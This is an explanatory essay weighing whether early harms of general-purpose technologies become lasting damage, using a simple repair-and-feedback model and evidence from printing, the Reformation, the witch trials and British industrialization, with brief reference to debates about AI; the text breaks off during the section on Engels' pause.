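# Whether the early harms of general-purpose technologies can become lasting damage

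## What a transition harm is, and when it counts as lasting damage

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of an economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Steam power and electricity are the usual examples. Printing and broadcasting also spread widely and had many offshoots, though they affected what people knew and believed more than how they made goods. Artificial intelligence may be the next. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) traces that view to a 2025 essay by two Princeton computer scientists, who compared AI with electricity, the car and the internet.

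The benefits of general-purpose technologies tend to come late. Steam power took decades to raise the living standards of most British workers, and in the meantime weavers lost their trades and cholera spread through crowded towns. A century later, dictators learned to use the radio. Some of this damage was gone within a generation, but some contributed to wars and persecutions that killed millions of people. AI has also begun to hurt people, and nobody yet knows whether its harms will fade as quickly or contribute to similar catastrophes.

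### The terms

A transition harm is damage that people suffer while their society is still adjusting to a new technology, before most of the benefits have arrived. Blaming a harm on a technology requires comparing it with what would have happened otherwise, which is easy to get wrong. One reader commenting on David Manheim's LessWrong post *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026) objected that deaths had outnumbered births in large cities since Roman times, and that child labour was normal wherever families were too poor to do without it. If that is right, the deaths in an 1840 mill town that count against industry are the excess over what an older kind of city would have had, plus the deaths of people whom the mills drew out of healthier villages.

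The end of a transition is no easier to date. Raven's *all iterations of the same one fundamental technological change* quotes the historian and novelist Ada Palmer, who treats the personal computer, the internet, the mobile phone, social media and generative AI as a single revolution. She compares it to the printing press, which kept having new effects for decades through pamphlets and eventually the newspaper. On that view, the present transition began about fifty years ago, and a harm from social media that looks settled may belong to the middle of it.

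A harm compounds when it produces further harm, so that it grows or sustains itself after the first shock. A mill closes, the town collects less in taxes, the schools get worse, and the next employer builds somewhere else. A harm fades when people, markets or institutions adjust in ways that shrink it. The mill workers' children may train for other work, or a new firm may take over the empty building.

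Lock-in is a situation that has become very hard or impossible to leave, even if most people would prefer another. It often results from path dependence, which means that the outcome depends on early events as well as present conditions. For example, two towns with the same soil, roads and laws can differ today because one of them lost its mill ninety years ago.

Lasting damage is a loss that outlives the transition. The phrase means little without a length of time attached to it, and four lengths are worth keeping apart:

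- **One lifetime.** A weaver of forty loses the trade and never earns as much again, but the weaver's children do as well as anyone else's.
- **A few generations.** The children do worse too, because the family could not pay for schooling or because the whole district went downhill. The loss is gone after a century or so.
- **Centuries.** The loss persists after every institution of the time has changed.
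- **For good.** Nothing that anyone does later can reverse it. Human extinction is the extreme case.

Deaths are hard to place on this list. After most epidemics and many wars, the population may recover its numbers in twenty years, but the deaths are still permanent for the people who died. Reporting only the recovery leaves out the larger part of the harm.

A lasting change may do no lasting damage. Handloom weaving disappeared as a mass trade in Britain well over a century ago. This harmed the weavers, but it is hard to find anybody living there today who is worse off for it. Manheim's post includes an older example, the argument that early writing mostly served palaces, temples and tax collectors, and that their subjects may have had more taken from them as a result. Bureaucracies have lasted for the five thousand years since, but most people would still rather live with written records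 than without them, so the net harm did not last. To show lasting damage, a historian has to find people who are worse off later than they would have been if the technology had arrived differently or not at all.

### A simple model of repair and feedback

One line of arithmetic is enough to show how compounding and fading pull against each other:

next year's harm = (1 − r + g) × this year's harm + new shocks

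Here r, the rate of repair, is the share of existing harm that adjustment removes each year, and g is the rate at which existing harm causes more harm. The model is an illustration. Nobody has measured r or g for printing or steam, and the figures that follow are invented.

The table shows what happens to the harm from a single shock at different rates of feedback, assuming a repair rate of 10% a year. The last column gives the total harm over all later years as a multiple of the first year's harm.

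| Feedback (g) | Yearly change | Time to halve or double | Time until a tenth is left | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10% | halves in 6.6 years | 22 years | 10 times |
| 5% | −5% | halves in 13.5 years | 45 years | 20 times |
| 8% | −2% | halves in 34 years | 114 years | 50 times |
| 9% | −1% | halves in 69 years | 229 years | 100 times |
| 12% | +2% | doubles in 35 years | never | no limit |

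How long a harm lasts depends on the gap between the repair rate, r, and the feedback rate, g. When g rises from 5% to 9%, a harm that would mostly have gone within a working life lasts for centuries, even though the initial shock and the repair rate are unchanged. Small differences in how a society copes can therefore matter more than the size of the initial shock. In this calculation, lowering g by a percentage point has the same effect as raising r by one. A law that shelters displaced workers' children from poverty lowers g, for example, while a retraining scheme that works raises r.

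Repeated shocks can make a temporary harm look permanent to the people living through it. If one unit of new harm arrives every year, with r at 10% and g at 5%, the total climbs towards 20 units and stays there, but it will fade once the shocks stop. Coal smoke, for example, hung over cities for generations because people kept burning coal, and much of it cleared when they stopped.

The model so far assumes that repair continues however bad things get, which is too optimistic. Repair depends on courts, newspapers, savings, doctors and voters, and a large enough harm can destroy them. To reflect this, we can set r to zero when harm exceeds 100 units. With feedback at 5%, a harm of 90 units then shrinks each year, while a harm of 110 units grows and doubles in about 14 years. Above the threshold, a society cannot recover by its own efforts, which is the strictest form of lock-in.

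Timing then matters as well as size. Two shocks of 60 units stay just under the threshold if they arrive eight years apart, because the first has shrunk to about 40 by the time the second arrives, but they cross it if they arrive seven years apart. A fast-changing technology could therefore do lasting damage even if none of its shocks were unusually large.

No real harm is a single number, and r and g change over time. The two rates are also hard to tell apart in practice. A historian who sees a harm shrink by 5% a year knows how much repair exceeds feedback, but not whether both were strong or whether repair was weak and feedback absent. Finding out requires studying the mechanism in each case.

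### How researchers tell cause from coincidence

Comparing towns that adopted a technology with towns that did not is usually misleading. Towns with an early printing press, for example, may already have been richer and more literate, in which case they would have developed differently even without it. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which chance or geography, rather than choice, determined who was exposed to what they are studying.

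The classic case comes from south London, where two companies sold water in the same streets in 1854. One had moved its intake up the Thames two years earlier, away from the city's sewage, while the other still pumped from the polluted stretch. Few households had chosen their supplier with cholera in mind, and both companies served rich and poor. In the first weeks of the epidemic, the physician John Snow counted 315 cholera deaths for every 10,000 houses on the dirty supply and 37 for every 10,000 on the cleaner one. Since the houses were otherwise much alike, the water was the most likely cause of the difference.

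More often, geography makes exposure to a technology more likely without fully determining it. Researchers then use an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts exposure and that they assume affects the outcome only through that exposure. Suppose hills block a radio station's signal, so that 60% of households can hear it in open country but only 20% can behind the hills. An extremist party that uses the station wins 2 percentage points more of the vote in open country than behind the hills. The hills made a difference of 40 points in reception and 2 points in votes, so the estimated effect of bringing the station to every household is 2 divided by 0.4, or 5 points.

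That answer depends on the assumption that the hills affected voting only through radio. If they also kept out roads and jobs, part of the 5 points comes from those differences. The data alone cannot settle whether the hills affected voting in other ways, so the researcher has to argue that they didn't. That argument gets harder to make as time passes, because a hill that plausibly affects voting only through radio over three years has many more chances to affect it in other ways over three centuries.

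Comparisons between places also miss effects that exposed and unexposed places share, which is a serious weakness when studying the worst harms. If the station helps a dictator to power, the villages behind the hills live under the dictatorship too, and the comparison will not count it. So the local effects of a technology are often the best measured. Wars and changes of regime did far more damage, but researchers have only a handful of countries to compare and must rely heavily on judgement.

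### Harari: learning by disaster

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks, that the early years of a powerful new technology go badly because "it takes time for humans to learn how to use it wisely". Nobody in 1800 had built an industrial society, so people experimented, and Harari gave humanity a C minus overall. In *Yuval Noah Harari on trust, the dangers of AI, power, and revolutions* (2025), an episode of the podcast Possible, he named two of these "experiments". One was European imperialism, based on the theory that an industrial country could not survive without an empire. The other was twentieth-century totalitarianism, whose leaders held that liberal democracies could not manage industrial power.

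Gibson (2024), in *Democrats vs dictators*, quotes a passage from Harari's *Nexus* that describes "more than a century of misery" before most people saw that there were better ways to get raw materials and markets. The book's main example for printing is the European witch hunts. Martin (2026), in *AI futures*, quotes Harari calling them a catastrophe of "toxic information" that more information made worse. Harari's word "experiment" suits industry better than printing, since people didn't print books about witches to test a way of organizing society.

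Harari's account relies most on the idea of a self-correcting mechanism, a part of a system that finds and fixes the system's own mistakes. Elections and a free press are examples. In the model, they keep r up. But they are slow, and Harari mainly fears that AI changes too fast for them. By the time people understand what a version of the technology has done to politics, they are dealing with a different technology. Reid Hoffman, the investor who co-hosts the podcast, replied that AI could speed up the correcting as well. Harari answered that people would then have to trust one AI to check another, with no independent way of knowing whether the checker was sound.

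For the thesis to hold, the disasters must have depended on the technology. That is only partly true of empire. In Harari's own account, the Spanish, Portuguese and Dutch conquered overseas with sailing ships, horses and gunpowder, so industrial technology accounts only for what steamships, locomotives and machine guns added. The link to totalitarianism is closer, since no government could have run such a state without trains, electricity and radio, but Britain and the United States had all of these and stayed democratic. *Nexus* points out that three years of up to 25% unemployment helped turn Germany into a dictatorship. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, it also treats the New Deal, the American response to the Great Depression, as a successful adaptation. The damage from a severe slump compounded in Germany, while the United States acted to repair it, and something besides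 technology has to explain the difference.

Harari would also need to show that Europeans gave up their empires because they had learned that empire was wrong. If they did, a later generation can hope to see its own errors sooner. There is less reason for that hope if the empires ended because two world wars had ruined Europe and the colonies fought for independence.

### Manheim: large transitions usually hurt first

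Manheim makes the narrower claim that the largest transitions harmed most of the people who lived through them, while the long-run gains, which Manheim does not dispute, went to their descendants. By Manheim's estimate, agriculture brought worse health and shorter lives for around ten thousand years, and the bad phase of industrialization lasted closer to a hundred. Vaccines, modern sanitation, refrigeration and washing machines, however, did good from the start. Manheim's explanation is that technologies that change production and coordination tend to strengthen people who already have power, often in ways that harm everyone else.

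The evidence is thin, as Manheim partly admits. It consists of two cases and a wider list of five transformations that came from ChatGPT. ChatGPT gave only benefits when Manheim asked neutrally about their near-term effects, but it also supplied a plausible case that each had been bad for most of the people it touched when he asked for one. Neither reply is good historical evidence. Manheim's figure of over a third of the British population working in factories in 1840 also looks wrong, since that would be close to everyone with a job, including farm labourers and servants. The claim that industry hurt "the vast majority" of those immediately affected therefore needs better support than that figure.

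Manheim ends with a forecast that applies only if, by 2040, there is artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond human limits, agree that the future has turned out at least moderately well. In that case, Manheim gives odds of 2:1, or about two chances in three, that people will widely agree AI was clearly doing more harm than good for some period along the way.

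The forecast could come true without any lasting damage, since a bad few months would satisfy it. Its condition also excludes every future in which things go permanently wrong. A stronger version would need a list of major technologies that someone compiled before looking at their effects, and a measure of how the typical person fared under each. It would also need a reason to group AI with the plough and the mill rather than with the vaccine.

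### Schlott: history is reassuring

Schlott (2026) takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, published in November 2026 by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Schlott accepts that AI threatens to upend how people live, work and think, but argues that history is a helpful guide because technology "makes lives better, not worse". This view is common among people who favour rapid development. The venture-capital firm a16z argued in 2023 that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, had set off a moral panic. The optimism is reasonable as a rule of thumb. *The technology bucket error*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, defends the rule that technological progress is good, so long as enough evidence can override it.

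Harari and Manheim already agree with Schlott's side that industry left people far richer. They are asking how much harm the transition did, and whether the next one is sure to end as well. The historian of books Sonja Drimmer (2025), in *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, complains that promoters of AI use the press as a slogan, as if history were a steady ascent from one invention to the next. To reassure anyone about the transition, Schlott's side would have to show that repair outpaced feedback in the past for reasons that still apply. A count of panics that came to nothing would help only alongside a count of warnings that came true.

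It would also have to allow for survivorship bias. People who study the history of technology necessarily live in societies that survived it, so their past will tend to look survivable whatever the odds were at the time. The close calls with nuclear weapons after 1945, which Harari counts towards the C minus, do not show up in any table of life expectancy.

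## Printing, 1450 to 1700: the Reformation and the witch trials

Johann Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type in the German city of Mainz by about 1450. Fifty years later, sixty of Europe's hundred largest cities had a press, and printers had produced nearly eight million books, perhaps more than scribes had copied in the previous thousand years. The Catholic Church was among their best customers. According to *Print and the Reformation*, half of the books published between 1450 and 1520 contained biblical texts, sermons, liturgy or devotional writing.

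The press had some part in two disasters that followed. From 1517 western Christianity split into Catholic and Protestant churches, and their followers fought one another for more than a century. Over much the same period, European courts tried about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000 of them. The religious split has lasted five hundred years, whereas the witch trials multiplied for several generations before the courts gave them up.

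### Did presses make cities Protestant?

Martin Luther, a friar who taught at the university of Wittenberg, attacked abuses in the Church in his Ninety-five Theses of October 1517. Earlier critics, such as Jan Hus in Bohemia, had made similar complaints without printers to spread them. Luther's publications had sold more than 300,000 copies by 1520. Other reformers put out pamphlets of about eight pages, which were cheap, easy to hide, and often read aloud to people who could not read. There were also single sheets with insulting pictures of the pope for people who could not read.

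Historians have long disagreed about whether the Reformation needed printing. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, in their classic history of the book, called the idea that printing produced it a "ridiculous thesis". Printers settled in large cities, where the customers were, and many of the largest cities stayed Catholic for other reasons. This helps explain why European cities with a press by 1500 were slightly less likely to turn Protestant than cities without one, a difference that would otherwise seem to support Febvre and Martin.

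Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, tried to avoid this problem by using distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable. Gutenberg's associates kept the method of casting type secret, so early printing spread outwards as they and their apprentices moved away. Rubin argues that a city's distance from Mainz should not have affected its religion except through printing. On that assumption, having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

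The effect was already shrinking by then. In an earlier version of the paper, Rubin (2012) estimates it at 52.1 points in 1530, 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. An early press seems to have influenced which cities converted first, while politics and the spread of presses elsewhere had more to do with which ones stayed Protestant.

A still earlier draft, Rubin (2011), matched 43 cities to the Prussian census of 1816. Using the same instrument, it found that cities within ten miles of an early press had a Protestant share 69.1 points higher, three centuries after Luther. Without the instrument, no measure of printing had a clear effect, and Rubin advised "extreme caution". The figure also fits badly with the later estimates, in which the effect falls from 52.1 to 28.7 points in seventy years. At that rate it would halve about every eighty years and be below 5 points by 1816. The census measures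 something slightly different, but the gap is so wide that the 1816 result is weak evidence.

Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, questions the use of distance from Mainz as an instrument, pointing out that more than 120 cities in what are now twelve countries had presses by 1480, so it is hard to see why that distance should still have mattered in 1500. Luther's ideas also travelled quickly. When printers near Wittenberg and printers more than 400 km away published the same pamphlet by Luther, the distant printers were on average only about a month behind.

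Zhao then took a regression in which the economist Davide Cantoni had linked Protestantism to distance from Wittenberg, and replaced Wittenberg with each of 25 other places. Twenty-four gave statistically significant results. Being close to Rome, the seat of the pope, appeared to make a German city Protestant, and the apparent effect was more than three times that of being close to Wittenberg. The likely reason is that neighbouring places resemble each other, so almost any pattern on a map correlates with distance from almost any point. In Zhao's simulations, distance from an irrelevant point looked significant 94% of the time.

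Those simulations overstate the danger somewhat, because they make the outcome depend entirely on distance from some other point, with no random variation, and real cities don't follow such an exact pattern. Rubin had also run a similar check in the 2011 draft. Within the Holy Roman Empire, the loose federation that covered Germany and some of its neighbours, distance from other major cities did not predict early presses the way distance from Mainz did. But across Europe as a whole, distance from Rome strongly predicted how many books a city printed. Presses probably helped Protestantism, but 29 points is a shaky estimate of how much.

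Cologne was one of the great printing centres of Germany, but its rulers kept it Catholic. Protestantism became permanent in Europe, though not in every place that had adopted it. Austria had a large Protestant population in the 1570s, which the Habsburg rulers mostly got rid of after 1620. In Augsburg, Lutherans outnumbered Catholics by seven to three in 1645, but they were a minority by the late eighteenth century.

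### What the deaths of printers reveal

Better evidence comes from the deaths of printers. Nearly 40% of the cities with printing had only one firm, and firms in the others often agreed not to compete. When a master printer died, the monopoly or agreement tended to break down. Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth* followed more than 7,000 firms and found that those whose owners died printed much less afterwards, but new firms moved in and the city's market stayed more competitive.

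Printers' deaths shortly before Luther's theses appeared in 1517 left some cities with more competition among printers than others, for reasons that had little to do with religion. Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, used this as a natural experiment. They sorted religious publications into more Protestant and more Catholic by the wording of their titles, which averaged more than 140 characters. Protestant material spread most in cities where several printers had been competing in 1517. Those cities were also more likely to pass laws that set up public schools and relief for the poor.

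In a summary for the LSE, Dittmar and Seabold explain how price competition led printers to publish religious controversy. One additional firm lowered the price of books in a city by 25%, which pushed printers to look for something their rivals were not selling. Religious controversy was new and sold well. *Media, markets and institutional change* adds that competition mattered most in cities with the least legal independence from feudal lords, where people had few other ways to press for change.

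A printer's death might have changed a city in some other way, for example by removing an influential opponent of reform, but that seems unlikely to have happened often enough to produce the whole pattern. The method also does not depend on a city's distance from any other place. It puts the focus on competition among printers rather than on the press itself. People in two cities that had each had a press for forty years could still have read quite different things in 1520 if one city had a single cautious printer and the other had four who needed customers.

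### From a divided church to war

Violence soon followed. In 1524 peasants across much of Germany rose against their lords. They borrowed the reformers' language for their demands, which printers reissued in thousands of copies. The lords killed perhaps 100,000 people putting down the revolt. Luther rejected the peasants' cause. Over the following decades Catholic and Lutheran princes fought each other until the Peace of Augsburg in 1555, which let each prince choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his territory.

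*Witch Trials*, by the economists Leeson and Russ (2017), describes a serious flaw in this treaty. Because the ruler's religion now decided everybody else's, converting a single prince could bring over a whole population. Both sides therefore had more reason than before to compete for territory, and they used the press to do it. Catholics and Protestants printed attacks on each other, although Protestants printed more, particularly in the languages ordinary people spoke, according to German History in Documents and Images.

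The Thirty Years' War began in Prague in 1618, when Protestant nobles threw two Catholic governors out of a castle window. By 1648 it had killed between 4.5 and 8 million people, most of them through hunger and disease. The Holy Roman Empire lost at least 15% of its population, and possibly as much as a third. The worst-hit districts did not return to their prewar populations until the eighteenth century.

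Historians regard the Thirty Years' War as a struggle over power and territory as well as religion. The Bohemian nobles were also defending their political privileges against the Habsburg dynasty. Spain wanted a safe route for its troops to the Netherlands, where it had been fighting a revolt since the 1560s. Denmark and Sweden wanted territory and influence on the Baltic coast. Lutheran Saxony began the war on the side of the Catholic emperor, and from 1631 Catholic France, whose chief minister was a cardinal, paid Lutheran Sweden to fight the emperor.

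Some places had presses but no religious war, and religious wars were fought before there were any presses. Both facts also count against the idea that printing led directly to religious war.

| Place | Presses by 1500 | Rival churches | Religious war at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| German lands | Many | Yes | Several, ending with the Thirty Years' War |
| France | Many | Yes | Repeated civil wars, 1562–1598 |
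| Swiss cantons | Several | Yes | Short wars in 1531, 1656 and 1712 |
| Italian states | Many | Very few Protestants | None on this scale |
| Spain | Many | Very few Protestants | None between Catholics and Protestants |
| Bohemia, 1419–1434 | None, as nobody in Europe had one | Yes | Fifteen years of war over the teachings of Hus |

Italy and Spain avoided a religious civil war partly because their inquisitions hunted down Protestants before there were enough of them to fight back. Repression failed in the Low Countries, where the Habsburgs burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555 but still faced a revolt. The Swiss had printers in Basel and Zürich and a population divided between two churches, yet the cantons mostly lived with the division and stayed out of the Thirty Years' War. A catastrophe therefore required princes who could gain land by fighting and foreign kings willing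 to pay for the princes' armies, as well as a press and a religious split.

Some invented figures show how much the answer depends on judgement. Suppose that the Reformation would have had a 40% chance of surviving without printing, and that an undivided Empire would have run a third of the actual risk of such a war. Without printing, Europe would then have faced 0.4 + (0.6 × ⅓) = 0.6 of the actual risk, so printing would be responsible for the remaining 40%. On a toll of 5 million, that is 2 million deaths. If the Reformation's chance without printing were 80%, printing's share would fall to about 13%, or 670,000 deaths. The comparisons between cities don't settle which figure is right, because they show which cities converted but not whether there would have been a Protestant movement to join without printing.

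### How the settlement of 1648 contained the conflict

The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the war, removed the flaw in the earlier treaty. Leeson and Russ explain that every territory in the Empire returned to the religion it had had on 1 January 1624 and kept it even if its prince later converted, so converting a prince no longer changed the religion of his subjects. In the Empire's parliament, Catholics and Protestants would also discuss religious matters separately and then negotiate, so neither side could outvote the other.

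In the simple model of repair and feedback, the diplomats did little to repair the division but sharply reduced its tendency to cause further harm. They did this through a kind of lock-in, in which each territory's religion became almost impossible to change and so pointless to fight over.

Religious minorities still fared badly under the arrangement. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg ordered some 20,000 Protestants to leave his lands. But the Empire had no other religious war close to the scale of the Thirty Years' War before it dissolved in 1806. This supports Harari's view that societies learn through disaster, although the Empire needed two attempts, 93 years apart. The first, the treaty of 1555, was also an attempt to learn from a war, but it helped to cause the Thirty Years' War, which was worse.

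### What readers and cities gained

People began to benefit from printing before the wars ended. Dittmar and Seabold found that book prices fell by 2.4% a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, or about nine-tenths in a hundred years. Part of this fall came from books becoming plainer, with fewer illustrations. Prices for books of the same kind fell by 1.7% a year, or a little over four-fifths in a century.

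Cheaper books changed what people learned. Before printing, the median professor at an Italian university earned about the same as a skilled worker. Dittmar found that professors' pay rose sharply once presses arrived, with the largest increases for those who taught scientific subjects such as anatomy and astronomy. Universities also gave more of their courses to science, and graduates moved towards scientific careers. These changes began before the Reformation, so Protestantism cannot have caused them.

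Merchants gained as well. The first printed mathematics books in Europe were manuals of commercial arithmetic, which taught bookkeeping and methods of payment without cash. Dittmar and Seabold found that cities that printed more of these manuals grew faster between 1500 and 1600. They again used printers' deaths to test the link, and only the deaths of printers who specialized in the manuals affected a city's growth. That makes it less likely that the manuals were simply a sign of a busy town.

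The Reformation also brought some gains. Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2017), in *Religious Competition and Reallocation*, document a huge shift of resources from religious to secular uses, which the reformers had not intended. Dittmar and Meisenzahl, in *The Protestant Reformation, Economic Institutions, and Development*, found that cities that had adopted laws providing public services such as schooling grew faster. Being Protestant made no difference to a city's growth once they took these laws into account.

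Printing therefore does not fit well with the idea that a new technology hurts people first and helps them later. Readers had cheap books by 1500, more than a century before the Thirty Years' War. For most people the harms and benefits came together and were unevenly shared. A merchant's son in Augsburg in 1550 benefited from printed arithmetic manuals, but better schools elsewhere did not compensate the some 20,000 people who died when the emperor's army stormed the Protestant city of Magdeburg in 1631.

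Over several centuries, printing did far more good than harm. Its gains kept growing because books helped people to write better books, while the Peace of Westphalia largely ended the religious wars within the Holy Roman Empire in 1648. If the Thirty Years' War had destroyed the universities and trading cities of western Europe as thoroughly as it destroyed Magdeburg, there would have been fewer people to pass those gains on.

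### How the witch trials spread

The harm from the witch hunts, Harari's main example, is easier to trace. Most people in medieval Europe believed in witches, but the Church discouraged trials, and in 1258 Pope Alexander IV issued a rule to prevent them. During the fifteenth century some theologians developed a more alarming theory that witches had made a pact with the devil and belonged to an organized conspiracy against Christian society.

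Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, turned this theory into a handbook, the *Malleus maleficarum* or "Hammer of Witches", printed in 1487. Church authorities had obstructed his investigations, so he aimed the book at princes and their judges. It explained how to find, question and convict witches, and endorsed torture, hearsay and indefinite detention, which ordinary trials did not allow. Printers in nine cities had published 28 editions by 1650, at a time when most books had only one.

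In 2024 three sociologists tested how much the *Malleus* influenced whether a city held its first witch trial. They used records on 553 cities in central Europe between 1400 and 1679, about a quarter of which held at least one trial. In an average year, about one edition of the book had been published in the previous decade. When nearly three had been published, the odds that a city would start trials were 30% higher. The effect was slow to appear, perhaps because officials needed time to read the book and discuss it.

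This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so the analysis compares decades rather than cities with and without the book. Anything else that was rising in those decades, such as religious tension, could produce a similar result. The sociologists did look for a local effect, but cities close to where printers issued the *Malleus* were no more likely to hold trials. The book could still have contributed, since copies travelled, but nobody has yet found a geographical pattern that would tie it firmly to the trials.

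The evidence more clearly rules out the possibility that printers issued the *Malleus* only because their cities were already eager to hunt witches. Only five of the nine cities that printed it held any trials, and three of those five held none after 1489.

The evidence for imitation is stronger. Cities were much more likely to begin trials if places nearby had recently held them. Cities with an above-average number of direct trading partners also had 27% higher odds of starting. The odds were far higher still for cities linked to other well-connected cities, although the size of this effect depends heavily on the choice of model. A council that had read about a satanic conspiracy might hesitate to hold trials, which were costly and could be dangerous, but it had less reason to hesitate once a respected neighbour had gone ahead.

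People spread the practice of witch-hunting along with the idea. In 1484 a chaplain in Ravensburg called in Kramer to advise on accusations against a group of women, and the court executed two of them. The chaplain used this success to get a better post in nearby Isny, where he promoted a hunt across the bishopric of Konstanz that killed dozens. Later, rulers could hire specialist witch commissioners, who made a career of such hunts and so had a strong incentive to keep finding witches.

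Imitation can multiply a handbook's effect. Suppose that each city that begins trials leads, on average, k other cities to begin. If k is below 1, one initial city leads to an average total of 1/(1 − k) cities, including itself. The total is two if k is 0.5, five if it is 0.8 and ten if it is 0.9, so a handbook that raised k only from 0.8 to 0.9 would double it. If k is above 1, trials keep spreading until few willing cities are left. The sociologists' figure of 30% excludes imitation because it holds the number of trials elsewhere constant. If the *Malleus* persuaded one city and three neighbours copied that city, only the first would count towards the book's measured effect.

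Trials also led to more trials within the same town. Judges who believed in a conspiracy used torture to get the names of accomplices. In 1628 Johannes Junius, a mayor of Bamberg, smuggled a letter out of prison to his daughter. He wrote that his confession was entirely false, and that his interrogators had made him go through the city street by street, naming people he had supposedly seen at witches' gatherings. Each of those people could then face the same questions. The hunt at Bamberg lasted for years and killed hundreds.

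### Religion, courts and weather

Printing cannot be the whole explanation, because the trials were so unevenly spread. More than half of them took place within 300 miles of Strasbourg. Spain, Italy and Portugal had plenty of presses but comparatively few trials. Printers in Venice even brought the *Malleus* back into circulation in 1574, after a gap of half a century. Three other explanations have had serious support, but each has problems.

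Leeson and Russ blame the witch trials on competition between churches. Where Catholics and Protestants both hoped to win followers, each could advertise its power against the devil by prosecuting witches, which a church without a rival had no need to do. They gathered data on more than 43,000 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries, and on more than 400 battles between Catholics and Protestants. Each additional battle was associated with about 8% more people on trial.

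The theory accounts well for why Spain and Italy had few trials, but it only partly fits the sociologists' data. More cities started trials in decades with more religious battles, yet the cities nearest the battles were less likely to start them. If trials were a form of advertising in contested territory, they should have been most common near the battles. New religious ideas may have encouraged both the fighting and the trials, without one causing the other. Fighting may also have kept the courts too busy to hunt witches.

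The economists Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama point instead to weak and fragmented legal systems. They studied France between 1550 and 1700 and argue that as the state became better at raising taxes, it also enforced the law more consistently, and local courts held fewer witch trials. Scotland is evidence against this view because it had severe hunts under fairly centralized procedures. The German evidence is mixed. Self-governing cities had almost six times the odds of starting trials, which fits the theory, but the odds were 82% lower in the Hanseatic League, an alliance of northern trading cities that were often just as independent. Leeson and Russ tested state capacity across Europe and found that it had very little effect, according to The Economist's *Toil and trouble*.

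The last possible cause is the weather. Summers in this period were often cold, harvests failed, and frightened villagers accused women of causing hailstorms. Emily Oster, another economist, argued in 2004 that trials were more common in colder decades. Neither Leeson and Russ nor the sociologists found such a link in their data. However, the sociologists' data cover only cities, and bad harvests may have mattered more in villages.

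These explanations are compatible. Weak courts explain how easily a hunt could start, religious rivalry gives a reason for starting one, and the handbook supplied a method. Researchers cannot separate the three statistically as cleanly as the printers' deaths allow for the Reformation, because nobody has found an accident that put the *Malleus* into some cities and kept it out of others.

### Why the trials stopped

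Leeson and Russ attribute the decline in witch trials to the Peace of Westphalia, arguing that churches had little to gain by advertising once the treaty had fixed each territory's religion. However, by their own figures, 60% of all defendants were tried between 1560 and 1630, so the peak had passed eighteen years before the treaty, while the Thirty Years' War was at its height. The treaty may have helped to prevent a revival, but it cannot have ended the worst of the witch-hunting.

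The historian Erik Midelfort argued that the largest witch hunts in south-western Germany collapsed in a crisis of confidence. They usually began with poor old women, whom few people defended. As torture produced more names, the accusations reached merchants, officials and their wives. The men who ran the town knew these results were absurd and began to doubt the method. This was a bad form of repair, because it started only after a great many people had died.

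Higher courts could act sooner. From 1624 the high court in Paris reviewed every death sentence for witchcraft in its large territory, and it overturned most of them. In Spain an inquisitor named Alonso de Salazar Frías spent much of 1611 questioning people in Navarre who had confessed to being witches, and he found no physical evidence to support their confessions. In 1614 the Inquisition adopted strict rules of proof, and its courts almost entirely stopped executing people for witchcraft, before the German hunts had peaked. The judges in Paris and Madrid were far from the panic and did not have to live among the accusers. They could also overrule local courts, a power nobody had over most German towns.

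Critics used the press too, with limited success. The physician Johann Weyer published a long attack on the trials in 1563, just as the worst period was beginning. In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit who had heard the confessions of condemned women, anonymously published a book arguing that torture would make anybody confess. His book had more influence than Weyer's, partly because many officials had by then seen this happen. The trials continued through the nearly seventy years between the two books, even though readers could buy arguments both for and against them.

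Many of the judges who ended the hunts still believed in witches but no longer trusted the confessions, and there was seldom any other proof. Legislators mostly acted after the judges. Parliament repealed the British law against witchcraft in 1736, more than fifty years after the last well-documented hangings for witchcraft in England.

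## Industrialization, 1760 to 1900: wages, lost trades and health

In the 1760s, inventors in the north of England began building machines that spun cotton. By 1900 the average British worker's pay bought about two and a half times as much as in 1780, but most of that rise came after 1840. In the meantime, hundreds of thousands of women lost their work spinning at home, handloom weavers fell into poverty, and people in the largest towns died much younger than people in the countryside.

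### Why steam's benefits came late

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, gives estimates of how much steam then added to the yearly growth of output per worker in Britain:

| Period | Added by steam each year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 percentage points |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
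| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

Output per worker grew by about 0.3% a year between 1800 and 1830, and steam accounted for less than a tenth of that growth. Steam's largest contribution came nearly a century after Watt's patent.

Early steam engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, which made them too expensive for most uses. In 1830, all the steam engines in the country supplied only about 165,000 horsepower. High-pressure engines, which also suited railways and ships, did not become common until the second half of the century. Kishtainy (2025) points out in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that the industries that used steam were also small. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of workers.

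This timing limits how much of the early damage we can blame on steam. People worked the first spinning machines by hand, and mill owners then drove larger ones with water wheels, so many women had lost their spinning work before steam had any noticeable effect on growth. Much of the early harm came from single-task inventions, while steam, the general-purpose technology, brought most of its gains later. Steam played a larger part in the harm from power looms and coal smoke in the following decades.

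### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels, whose family part-owned a cotton mill in Manchester, wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen (2009) named the period after him in *Engels' pause*. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (what wages could buy) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

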